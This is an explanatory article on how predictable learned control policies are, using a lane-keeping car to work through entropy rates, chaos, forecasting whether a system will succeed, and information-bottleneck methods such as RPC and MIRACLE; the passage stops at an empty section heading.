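# Predictability of learned control policies, and what it does for robustness and human oversight

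## Control policies and the several meanings of predictable

A control policy is a rule that sets what a machine does next from what it senses now. Engineers write some policies by hand, such as a thermostat's rule for switching the heating on below one temperature and off above another. Other policies come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts the rule to raise the score. Researchers have used it to make simulated bodies walk, four-legged robots trot and robotic hands handle objects. The resulting rule is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading those numbers what the machine will do on a wet road.

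People who work beside machines run by learned control policies, or who are responsible for them, want the machines to be predictable, but they can mean different things by this. A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know that it will arrive. The driver in the next lane wants to know where the car will be in three seconds, and the manufacturer wants to know in what weather it will leave the road. A policy can be predictable enough for the passenger but not for the driver in the next lane.

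### A car in its lane

One example of a control task is keeping a car in its lane on a motorway among other cars. The state $s_t$ is everything about the situation at time $t$ that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of all the cars, the wind, and the grip of the tyres. The observation $o_t$ is what the sensors report about the state, such as a camera image and the distance to the lane markings. The action $a_t$ is a steering angle and a throttle setting. The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation, and it is deterministic if, for each observation, it puts all the probability on one action. When the observation contains the whole state, textbooks write $\pi(a \mid s)$ instead.

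After each action the world moves to a new state, by physics and by what the other drivers do. The sequence of states and actions in one run is the trajectory. A designer also supplies a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, a number for each step: perhaps one point for every tenth of a second in the lane, a small deduction for a jerk of the wheel and a very large one for a collision. Adding up the rewards of a run gives the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

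$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a point the car earns ten seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now.

Training mostly happens in a simulator. The policy starts by acting more or less at random. The algorithm records what happens, raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected, and lowers the probability of the others. It repeats this process, often for millions of steps.

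$J$ does not measure how easily anyone could have predicted the trajectory. If a car that always passes lorries with the same margin and a car that weaves past them earn the same return, training does not favour the steady one. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues start from this point in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023), and add that designers often train a policy alone and then deploy it among people and other machines that need to predict its movements. Training can reward predictability indirectly, since a weaving car might cause collisions that lower its return, but only if the simulated drivers get confused as real drivers do.

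Many algorithms go further and reward randomness. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$ to each step's reward for spreading probability over many actions. The policy therefore learns to succeed "while acting as randomly as possible", and it explores more widely during training. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how heavily randomness is weighted relative to reward.

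### Surprise in bits

The $H$ in that bonus is entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability since Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948. For a random variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs to ask to learn which value occurred. If the car steers left with probability 0.1, holds the wheel with probability 0.8 and steers right with probability 0.1, its action has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Three equally likely actions would give 1.58 bits, and an action that is certain to occur would give zero.

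Knowledge lowers entropy. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains in $X$ once an observer knows $Y$, and the difference is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

the number of bits that $Y$ tells about $X$. Suppose the car has drifted left half of the time and right half of the time, and the policy always steers back. To someone who cannot see the drift, the steering carries one bit of surprise; to someone who can see it, none. The mutual information between drift and steering is therefore one bit. If the policy steers the correct way only nine times in ten, the figure drops to 0.53 bits.

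A third quantity measures what a wrong forecast costs. If the true probabilities are $p$ and an observer believes $q$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when the observer's beliefs $q$ match the policy's actual probabilities $p$, and positive otherwise. If a policy steers left nine times in ten, a forecaster who says "fifty-fifty" has an average of 0.53 extra bits of surprise per forecast, and one who has the odds backwards has 2.54. The surprise is infinite for a forecaster who has ruled out something that then happens. An observer's average surprise is the sum $H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$. No forecaster can remove the first term, which comes from chance, but better information or more thought can shrink the second, which comes from the observer's ignorance.

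A trajectory is a long string of random variables, and its total entropy usually grows with its length, so the natural measure is an average per step. The entropy rate of a sequence of states $X_0, X_1, \dots$ is

$$h=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,H(X_0,X_1,\dots,X_T).$$

When the next state depends only on the present one, the formula is easy to use. One computes the entropy of the next state for each present state, then averages these entropies, weighting each by the share of time the system spends in that present state.

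Suppose an onlooker records only which of two lanes the car is in, once a second. If the car stays in its lane with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1, each second adds $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits of uncertainty. If it stays with probability 0.5, each second adds one bit. Over ten seconds, the total is 4.7 bits in the first case, equivalent to a choice among about 26 equally likely paths, and 10 bits in the second, equivalent to 1,024 paths.

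Both cars in this example spend half their time in each lane, so the entropy of their position at a random moment is one bit in either case. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the entropy of the places a system visits can be high while the entropy of its path is close to zero. This happens, for example, when a system almost always alternates between two places. Similarly, a car that changes lane with probability 0.9 every second has an entropy rate of 0.47 bits per second, the same as the car that stays in its lane with probability 0.9. Entropy measures regularity, and a regular manoeuvre may still be dangerous. The entropy rate also depends on how the onlooker records the position. Recording it to the nearest ten centimetres, ten times a second, would have given different numbers, so entropy rates are comparable only between policies recorded in the same way.

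### Five things one may want to predict

Most disagreements about whether a policy is predictable go away once people say what they are trying to predict. Five targets of prediction recur in the literature.

| Target of the forecast | Measure | The question for the car |
|---|---|---|
| The next action, given the state | $H(A_t \mid S_t)$ | With all positions and speeds known, which way will it steer? |
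| The next action, given past actions | $H(A_t \mid A_0,\dots,A_{t-1})$ | From the record of the steering wheel alone, what comes next? |
| The path of states | Entropy rate of the states | Where on the road will it be in each of the coming seconds? |
| The outcome | Entropy of the final result | Will it take the exit for the airport? |
| Failure | Error of the best available forecast of success or failure | Will this journey, in this fog, end safely? |

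Researchers call a policy simulatable if a person can make the first of these forecasts. They call a movement legible if an onlooker can infer its goal early, which is a form of the fourth forecast.

The first two rows are related by an inequality. A policy without memory acts only on the current state, so once the state is known, past actions do not help predict the next one. $H(A_t \mid S_t)$ therefore cannot exceed $H(A_t \mid A_0,\dots,A_{t-1})$. The gap can be large. A deterministic driving policy's steering is easy to predict from past steering on an empty straight road, but on a mountain road the same policy's steering looks erratic to anyone who cannot see the bends.

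Sometimes a policy cannot make both its actions and the resulting movement regular. Suppose a gust pushes the car one unit to the left or right every second, with equal probability, and the car senses each gust as it comes. If the policy cancels every gust, the car drives straight and its position has an entropy rate of zero, but the steering has an entropy rate of one bit per second. If the policy keeps the wheel fixed, these rates are swapped and the car wanders across the road. Both policies are deterministic. A designer who asks for "more predictable behaviour" without saying which row of the table they mean could get either one.

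Predictability also depends on who makes the forecast and what they know. An engineer with a copy of a deterministic policy and a live feed from its sensors can compute the next action exactly by running the copy. The driver in the next lane has only a few seconds of observed movement and experience with human drivers. A separate model trained on thousands of recorded trajectories falls between these two. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a fixed policy "predictable" when standard inference algorithms can easily forecast the next state from past ones. Low entropy in that sense means that the minimum possible error is low for every observer. A particular observer's error may still be well above that minimum, because the divergence term may remain large for a person who has the wrong idea of how the machine works.

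### Cases that pull the meanings apart

Even in a deterministic world, a deterministic policy can be hard to predict when the starting state isn't known exactly. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker with SAC, removed the randomness from the trained policy, and started several runs that differed only in the angle of the torso, by 0.0005 degrees. After 50 steps the runs had diverged, and the total reward varied considerably from run to run.

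This sensitivity is what mathematicians call chaos. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart separate at an exponential rate,

$$\delta_t\approx e^{\lambda t}\,\delta_0,$$

and the system is sensitive in this way when the largest such rate, the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, is positive. *Chaos* proper also requires that the trajectories stay within a bounded region, as those of the walker do. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, as the horizon beyond which forecasts of the state become effectively meaningless. That is a rule of thumb, since within one Lyapunov time an error grows only by a factor of 2.7. A better measurement at the start does lengthen the forecast, but every extra decimal digit of accuracy buys the same fixed number of steps, $2.3/\lambda$.

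Young and Pugeault found that the chaos came from the control policy. The same simulated bodies had a Lyapunov exponent of zero when left without any action, but with a trained policy, the walker and a running "cheetah" became chaotic under all three algorithms they tried. Simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, stayed stable under two of the three. They connect this to the reward, which in those tasks is given for holding the system at a fixed place. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), their follow-up, attributes the chaos to rewards that constrain only some dimensions of the state and leave the others free to diverge. The reward for a walking humanoid, for instance, depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso but not on the limbs. On that task, they measured an exponent of 0.19 for a SAC policy, and 0.0034 after training it further to stay close to one successful run.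 If these figures are per simulation step, the Lyapunov time rose from about five steps to nearly three hundred.

The original walker is perfectly predictable in the sense given in the first row of the table, and its entropy rate, computed from exactly known states, is also zero. Yet nobody with real sensors can predict where its legs will be a few seconds later. Chaos prevents long forecasts, but an observer who measures the state at every step can still forecast the next step well. The return may not reveal the problem either, because, as Young and Pugeault note, a policy's return can be steady even when its long-run movements are impossible to predict.

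Chess can show the reverse combination, in which the steps are surprising but the outcome is predictable. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, explains that believing Garry Kasparov is the better player means predicting that the final position will be a win for him, even if one cannot guess his moves. Similarly, a visitor riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. People playing against a strong chess program also cannot predict its moves but can expect it to win, though a second copy of the program could predict every move if the program is deterministic.

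Forecasting that a chess player will win requires knowledge about the player, not just an inability to predict the moves. Someone who picks legal moves at random is just as hard to anticipate, but can safely be expected to lose. In Yudkowsky's example of the airport drive, to forecast an arrival at the airport, the visitor has to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. None of the three can be assumed for a learned policy. The designer chose the reward, but has to test whether the trained policy steers toward what the designer had in mind, and whether it does so on roads unlike those in the simulator.

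One reader replied to the essay with the example of a pinball. Its path off the bumpers can't be calculated, but it ends in the hole at the bottom, and gravity needs no intelligence to bring it there. A random policy can have a certain outcome for the same reason. If the car chooses its lane by a coin toss every second in an empty tunnel with one exit, its path has an entropy rate of one bit per toss, the highest possible for two lanes, but it still comes out at the far end. The surroundings determine this outcome, and an observer who knows the odds of each step can derive the outcome from those odds. This method fails for Kasparov. An observer might assign well-calibrated odds to each of his possible moves, but a player who drew moves from those odds would eventually blunder, so the derived forecast would be wrong.

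A thermostat is similar to the lane-keeping car. The temperature of the room is easy to predict, but the switching of the heating is not, because it depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A controller adjusts its actions to offset disturbances, as the car does in gusts, so a good controller often has to act irregularly to keep the outcome steady.

Finally, a policy can be predictably wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, a collection of definitions for terms raised by an expert panel, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) distinguish predictability from reliability because a system can fail in a way that everyone foresaw. In the 2026 measurements, Young and Pugeault also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, on the walking humanoid. Its policy had an exponent of 0.012, one sixteenth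 of SAC's, and so looked far more orderly, but it earned a return of 28 compared with SAC's 920. The PPO humanoid had hardly learned to walk, so its motion had few ways to diverge. Further training for stability lowered its exponent to 0.005 and its return to 4.

### Predicting whether a system will succeed

The most general formal account of predictability concerns the last row of the table. It first appeared as a preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its current version is a journal article of January 2026. In it Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, set aside what a system does and ask whether one can anticipate how well it will turn out. They call the quantity of interest validity, $V$. It may stand for a safe arrival, a correct answer, or any other indicator that somebody cares about and can measure. An instance $i$ (one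 journey), a system $s$ (the car) and a user $u$ together have some true probability $p(V \mid i,s,u)$ of each level of validity. Averaging over the cases that occur gives the expected validity $\mathbb{V}$, which is ordinary performance. Unpredictability is a separate number:

$$\mathbb{Q}_b=\min_{f\in F_b}\ \text{average of}\ S\big(f(i,s,u),\,V\big).$$

The average is over the cases that occur and their results. $F_b$ is the family of forecasters $f$ that a budget $b$ allows, for example all formulas with at most $b$ input features. The penalty $S$ compares the forecast with the result and is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). A system's unpredictability is the average error that the best forecaster in $F_b$ still makes in predicting its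 success.

Unlike the entropy rate, this definition depends on the forecaster. The two are still related, because with a logarithmic penalty the average error is the entropy of $V$ given the case plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a larger budget can reduce only the divergence. The preprint uses a biased coin to illustrate the irreducible error. A forecaster who knows that heads comes up with probability 0.7 still has an average Brier score of 0.21, however much computation they use.

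Six imaginary self-driving cars show what the definition of predictability adds to a measure of average performance. All six complete 62.5 per cent of their journeys. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is and car B's on the fog, so a forecaster needs only one input to predict where each will fail. For C and D the forecaster needs both inputs, and for E and F no simple formula using these two inputs works. If each journey either succeeds or fails outright, someone who knows only the average and always forecasts 0.625 has a Brier score of 0.23. That person can do little better for E and F, but can sharply reduce the error for A by checking the route on a map, and the owner can then avoid using the car on winding roads. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which success is foreseeable the validity envelope, and they argue that knowing it can make even a fragile system useful.

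The forecaster can be a person, the system itself reporting its confidence, or a separate program trained on test results. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecaster of the last type for a competition in which programs steered simulated animals to food. It predicted success from the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position, with a Brier score of 0.154. Predictions based only on each agent's average success rate scored worse, at 0.176, and those based only on the overall success rate scored 0.248. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was acting. In the evidence the article reviews, people do worse than the forecasting program. When Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether laypeople could tell when an AI system would answer correctly, the average score was about 0.25, which is what a person gets by answering "fifty-fifty" every time. Programs that forecast the performance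 of general AI models have meanwhile improved quickly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers build an "ability profile" of a model and use it to forecast results on new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". Taken literally, this cannot be right. A car that crashes on every journey has an unpredictability of zero, the same as a car that never crashes, so the rule would rank it above any car that crashes only occasionally. They acknowledge that a model which always fails is fully predictable, and in their formal treatment they look for a balance between low $\mathbb{Q}$ and high $\mathbb{V}$. Elsewhere they make a milder claim that few people would dispute, that the more predictable system is preferable if all else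 is equal.

In one of the article's examples, a program has to route complaints to one of five departments. The article defines the program's predictability as the probability that the best forecaster correctly says whether a given complaint will reach the right department. It gives a predictability of 0.70 for a program that sends everything to a department that should get 15 per cent of the complaints, and 0.20 for one that picks a department at random. Neither figure fits the definition, because a forecaster who always says "wrong" is right 85 per cent of the time about the first program and 80 per cent about the second. A measure of this type can easily mislead, since worthless systems score well because they fail so often.

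A less reliable system can be the better choice if its failures are predictable and someone can decline to use it. Suppose car A can complete 62.5 per cent of journeys and its failures are forecast perfectly, while another car completes 99.9 per cent and fails without warning. Out of a thousand journeys, the owner of car A takes 625 and has no accident, while the owner of the other car takes all thousand and has one. If a completed journey is worth one unit, car A is the better choice only when the harm from an accident exceeds 374 units, as it easily would in a motorway crash but not for a misrouted complaint. Real forecasts are imperfect but can still help. Zhou and colleagues report a test in which a small program forecast the failures of GPT-3 language models at reformatting data. Rejecting the tasks with a forecast chance of success below 1 per cent removed 46 per cent of the failures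 and 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, which raised the share of correct results from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent.

The framework deliberately leaves out the path a system takes, on the grounds that predicting every action of a self-driving car during a journey is impossible and unnecessary. It also distinguishes simple behaviour from predictable success. A program that sends every complaint to the same department is easy to describe, but knowing which complaints it gets right requires solving the routing problem. A forecast of safe arrival suits a passenger deciding whether to get in, but a cyclist whom the car is about to overtake needs to know how much room it will leave.

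## Limiting the information a policy takes in

Each image from a self-driving car's camera contains millions of bits, but staying in a lane takes only the few that give the car's position between the markings and its direction. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses this example to argue that learned policies take in far more information than they need. Ordinary training gives a policy no reason to ignore the extra information. If a row of trees precedes every left turn in the simulator, the policy may steer by the trees, and anyone predicting its steering then has to know about them too. One way to simplify a policy is to limit how many bits reach the part that chooses the action.

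People often act on very little information. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, point to psychologists' finding that people catch a ball by running so as to keep it at a fixed place in their field of view, which brings them to the landing point. With this shortcut, a fielder doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed, the wind and their own motion to compute where the ball will land. An onlooker who knows the shortcut needs only one angle to predict which way the fielder will run.

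### A noisy channel inside the policy

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general way of finding such summaries. Given an input $X$ and a target $Y$, it looks for an intermediate quantity $Z$ that minimises

$$\beta\, I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y),$$

so that $Z$ keeps few bits about the input but many about the target. In reinforcement learning the input is what the policy observes, here written $s$, and the reward usually takes the place of the second term.

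The first step is to cut the policy in two. An encoder $\phi(z \mid s)$ turns the observation into a list of numbers $z$, the representation, and a second network $\pi(a \mid z)$ chooses the action from $z$ alone. Since the observation can affect the action only through $z$, the action cannot contain more information about it than $z$ does:

$$I(S;A)\le I(S;Z).$$

The data-processing inequality implies that limiting how much information a policy's representation holds about its observations also limits how much its actions can carry. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) applies this inequality, among other tools, to policies that have to infer something hidden about their surroundings.

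The encoder also has to be random. Making $z$ short is not enough, because a single number of unlimited precision could carry a whole image in its decimals. Noise blurs the decimals. The encoder therefore outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for each number in the list, and the policy uses

$$z=\mu(s)+\sigma(s)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Because $z$ still varies smoothly with the network's weights, ordinary gradient training works through the noise.

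The third step is to count the bits. The mutual information is the average divergence between what the encoder outputs for one observation and what it outputs overall:

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\phi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p)\big],$$

where $p(z)$ is the average of $\phi(z \mid s)$ over every observation the policy meets. With camera images nobody can compute that average. Alexander Alemi and colleagues, in 2017, popularised a way round this for deep networks, the variational information bottleneck. It replaces $p$ with a simpler distribution $m$, called the prior, and uses the identity

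$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\phi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,m)\big]=I(S;Z)+D(p\,\|\,m).$$

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information, whatever the prior. If training pushes the left side below a limit, the true information is below it as well. When encoder and prior are both normal distributions, with means $\mu,\mu_m$ and standard deviations $\sigma,\sigma_m$, the cost in bits is

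$$\log_2\frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma}+\frac{\log_2 e}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_m)^2}{\sigma_m^2}-1\right].$$

Suppose again that the car has drifted left half of the time and right half of the time. The encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 0.5, written $N(-1, 0.5^2)$, for a drift to the left, and $N(1, 0.5^2)$ for a drift to the right. Measured against the prior $N(0,1)$, either one counts as 1.18 bits. The true information is only 0.91 bits, slightly under one bit because the noise puts $z$ on the wrong side of zero about once in 44 times. The other 0.27 bits come from the prior's poor fit to the encoder's outputs, and a prior with one hump at $-1$ and another at 1 would remove them.

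Training then maximises the return minus this number of bits multiplied by a penalty weight. If the weight is zero, the encoder can make its noise negligible. If the weight is very high, the encoder outputs the prior for every observation, so the policy's actions cannot depend on what it observes.

### Charging for each observation separately

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) added this penalty to an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future return. They used a standard normal distribution as the prior for every observation. They expected the penalty to help most early in training, when the policy has seen few situations, and similar ones, and accidental correlations like the one with the trees are most common.

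Noise causes problems for a policy that it does not cause for a network that labels images. A noisy policy may take a bad action that ends the run before it reaches later rewards, and noise in the critic makes the learning signal erratic. Igl and colleagues therefore switch the noise off, setting $z$ to its mean, whenever the policy gathers experience or the critic makes an estimate. They leave it on only in part of the calculation that updates the policy. Without noise there too, the bottleneck would become just a penalty on the size of the numbers in $z$. The count of bits does not strictly apply to the policy when it runs without noise, since an exact mean can carry unlimited detail. But the second network has learned from noisy representations, so it is unlikely to depend on that detail.

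Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an explicit limit, $I(Z;S)\le I_c$, and use the same normal prior. They also include the information penalty in the reward, so a policy can earn more by going where it needs to see less. (Their printed formula adds the penalty to the reward, but the objective above it requires subtracting it.) They found that if the penalty has a high weight at the start of training, it outweighs the reward and the policy never becomes good at the task. They therefore begin with a noiseless encoder and raise the weight gradually, so the encoder first learns what is useful and then learns to discard the rest.

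Pacelli and Majumdar count the bits in a different way. Their encoder has a memory, and they penalise what the representation reveals about the physical state, such as the positions and velocities of robot and ball, summed over all time steps. To estimate it they train a further network $F$ to tell genuine pairs of state and representation from shuffled pairs, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[F]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{F}\big].$$

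The more the representation reveals about the state, the easier the pairs are to tell apart. This estimate needs no prior, but it tends to underestimate the information, whereas the variational bound overestimates it. Penalising this estimate is therefore riskier, since a representation could keep information that $F$ does not detect.

Recent work on robot arms uses both methods. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty of the second type to behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns by copying recorded demonstrations, without a reward. The penalty applies to the combined features from the camera, the joint sensors and the written instruction. On ten simulated tabletop tasks with different goals, it cut the estimated information to a quarter and raised the success rate from 76.2 to 83.8 per cent. The gain was under two points on a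 benchmark whose images show little besides the robot and one object, which is consistent with the idea that the penalty removes clutter. Because the encoder adds no noise, the exact mutual information between continuous quantities is generally infinite, so the measured drop is in the information that the estimating network could detect. *DyGRO-VLA* (2026) puts the same kind of estimate into the training loss of a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

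A penalty on information may do nothing unless the network's design suits it. *IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a robot policy act on the internal features of a video-generation model, passed through an encoder with the standard normal prior. Without a bottleneck, the policy succeeded in 73.4 per cent of trials in altered scenes. Penalising the information in each feature separately gave 73.2 per cent. Adding a module that first summarised the features across space and time gave 74.3 per cent without the penalty and 79.1 per cent with it. Intermediate penalty strengths worked best.

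### Limiting what the action reveals about the state

A designer can also leave the representation alone and limit the information between state and action directly. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, do this with an algorithm called MIRACLE. They compare the policy with a distribution $\rho(a)$ over actions that ignores the state, and change the reward at each step to

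$$r(s,a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho(a)}.$$

For a given policy, the average penalty is smallest when $\rho$ matches how often the policy takes each action overall, and it then equals $\lambda I(S;A)$. MIRACLE learns $\rho$ from the actions in its stored experience.

In the earlier example, the car holds the wheel in 80 per cent of steps and steers left or right in 10 per cent each. If the state always determines which action the car takes, holding the wheel takes $\log_2(1/0.8)=0.32$ bits and a turn takes $\log_2(1/0.1)=3.32$ bits. The average is 0.92 bits, the entropy of the action. Rare actions take more bits than habitual ones, so training keeps a rare action only where it adds enough reward to justify the extra bits.

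SAC, which gives a bonus for random actions, is a special case of this approach. If $\rho$ gives every action the same fixed probability, the penalty equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, so penalising departures from uniform randomness is the same as rewarding entropy. Choosing one of three actions with certainty would then add 1.58 bits to the penalty, however often the policy takes that action. The difference from a learned $\rho$ is clearest when the penalty per bit is very high. SAC's policy then acts uniformly at random, but a policy with a learned $\rho$ settles on whatever behaviour gets the most reward without using the state, which on a straight road would be to hold the wheel.

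For a fixed $\rho$, and with natural logarithms, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\rho(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. One can then alternate between recomputing $\rho$ from the policy and the policy from $\rho$. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that this alternation converges when the estimates of later returns stay fixed. They have no such proof for the full procedure, in which those estimates also change, though it did converge in a small grid world. On simulated robots, with ten training runs per task, MIRACLE consistently beat SAC on bodies with few joints, but on only some of the harder bodies. Leibfried and Grau-Moya suggest that it may not help because it favours actions close to past ones, which are not always the best.

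Low information between state and action does not guarantee regular behaviour. Since $I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$, a policy can reach zero by always taking the same action or by choosing actions at random regardless of the state. Wu and Sims (2026) saw something like the random case in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simpler relative of MIRACLE to cross small grids with holes or a cliff, with 50 runs at each of many penalties on information. The policies that used less information earned less reward, and their results varied more from run to run, which Wu and Sims attributed to more diffuse choices of action.

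Wu and Sims also mapped how many bits of information the policy uses in each square of the grid. When the penalty on information was high, the policy used almost none in most squares, because it acted there from habit. It still used many bits in squares beside a hole, near the goal or on the narrow path above the cliff, where a wrong step is serious. Wu and Sims interpret the number of bits in each square as a prediction of how long a person would hesitate before choosing, but the times come from the simulation, and its two constants are arbitrary.

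### Charging only for what is new

Most of what a camera shows was already there a tenth of a second earlier. A fixed prior charges for it again with every image. Robust Predictable Control (RPC), the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, limits the information in the whole sequence of observations instead:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};z_{1:\infty})\big]\le C.$$

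The variational bound again needs a prior, this time over sequences of representations. A prior that treats all time steps as independent leads back to the earlier methods. RPC uses one that predicts each representation from the last one and the action just taken:

$$m(z_{1:\infty}\mid a_{1:\infty})=m(z_1)\prod_t m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

The first factor is a standard normal distribution, because nothing comes before the first observation. The others come from a neural network that learns along with the policy. In effect it is a model of the world, but it forecasts the next representation and never has to reconstruct an image. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each new observation has its own cost,

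$$c_t=\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t),$$

and Eysenbach and colleagues require the expected discounted sum of these costs to stay within $C$. They treat the discount factor as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step, after which the policy uses no more bits.

This sum bounds the information each observation adds to the earlier representations and actions. It does not bound the mutual information between the two sequences, because actions affect later states, so information also flows from the representations to the states. For example, if a car ignores the road and picks its lane by coin toss, $c_t$ is zero, yet its position reveals every toss. For a designer who wants to limit what a policy takes in, the information added by each observation is more useful than the mutual information.

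With a price of $\lambda$ per bit, the constraint becomes a change to the reward:

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big(\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big).$$

As Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, the policy is penalized only for the bits in its representation that the model had not already predicted.

Suppose the encoder outputs $N(1, 0.5^2)$. Against the fixed prior $N(0,1)$, the formula gives 1.18 bits, as before. If the model had forecast $N(0.9, 0.6^2)$, which is close to the encoder's output, the formula would give 0.06 bits, about 95 per cent less. At ten observations a second, the same encoder uses roughly 12 bits a second measured against the fixed prior and 0.6 measured against the forecast.

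An observation takes many more bits when the forecast is wrong, though. If the model forecasts $N(0.9, 0.6^2)$ and the encoder then outputs $N(-1, 0.5^2)$, perhaps because another car has cut in, that observation takes 7.3 bits, compared with 1.18 under the fixed prior. The predicted prior still uses fewer bits on average as long as such surprises make up less than about 15 per cent of observations. If they were more common, the model would learn in training to make vaguer forecasts.

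The idea of a refund comes from data compression, where it is literal. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) describes a controller that knows the reward and guides a distant robot over a slow radio link. The robot draws candidate actions from its own policy, and the controller sends only the number of the candidate to use. As the robot learns to imitate the controller, good candidates appear earlier in its list, so the messages get shorter. RPC sends no messages, but its penalty measures the same mismatch between a forecast and the distribution it must match.

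Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of past transitions from storage, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. Compute the information cost of each transition and subtract $\lambda$ times that cost from its reward.
3. Update a network $Q$ that estimates the total modified reward to come.
4. Update the encoder, the model and the policy together, so as to raise $Q(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big(\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\log\phi(z_t\mid s_t)\big)$.
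5. Adjust the price $\lambda$.

The fourth step makes the model, the encoder and the policy depend on one another. The model learns to forecast representations, the encoder learns to produce representations that are easy to forecast, and the policy learns actions that lead to states where the forecasts are accurate. A constant representation would be the easiest to forecast, but then the policy could not respond to anything, and $Q$ would fall. $Q$ receives the full state with no bottleneck, but this gives the finished policy no extra information because the policy runs without $Q$.

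Designers would find it hard to guess a good price per bit, so RPC sets it automatically. The designer chooses a budget $C$, and the algorithm compares it with the average cost $\bar c$ in the batch:

$$\log\lambda\leftarrow\log\lambda-\eta\,(C-\bar c),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the policy uses 1.3 bits per observation on a budget of 0.3, the price goes up, and if it uses less than the budget the price comes down. In the theory $C$ is the budget for a whole run, but in this update it works as a limit per observation. The price starts at one millionth, so the policy is at first almost free to look at everything, much as in Lu and colleagues' gradual scheme.

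The methods differ mainly in what they count and in what they compare it with.

| Method | Information it limits | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues | From each observation to the representation | A fixed normal distribution |
| Lu and colleagues | The same, also charged in the reward | A fixed normal distribution |
| Pacelli and Majumdar | Between physical state and representation | Shuffled pairs |
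| SAC | From state to action | A fixed uniform distribution |
| MIRACLE | From state to action | The policy's own action frequencies |
| RPC | What each observation adds to the past | A forecast from the last representation and action |

### Returns on a fixed budget

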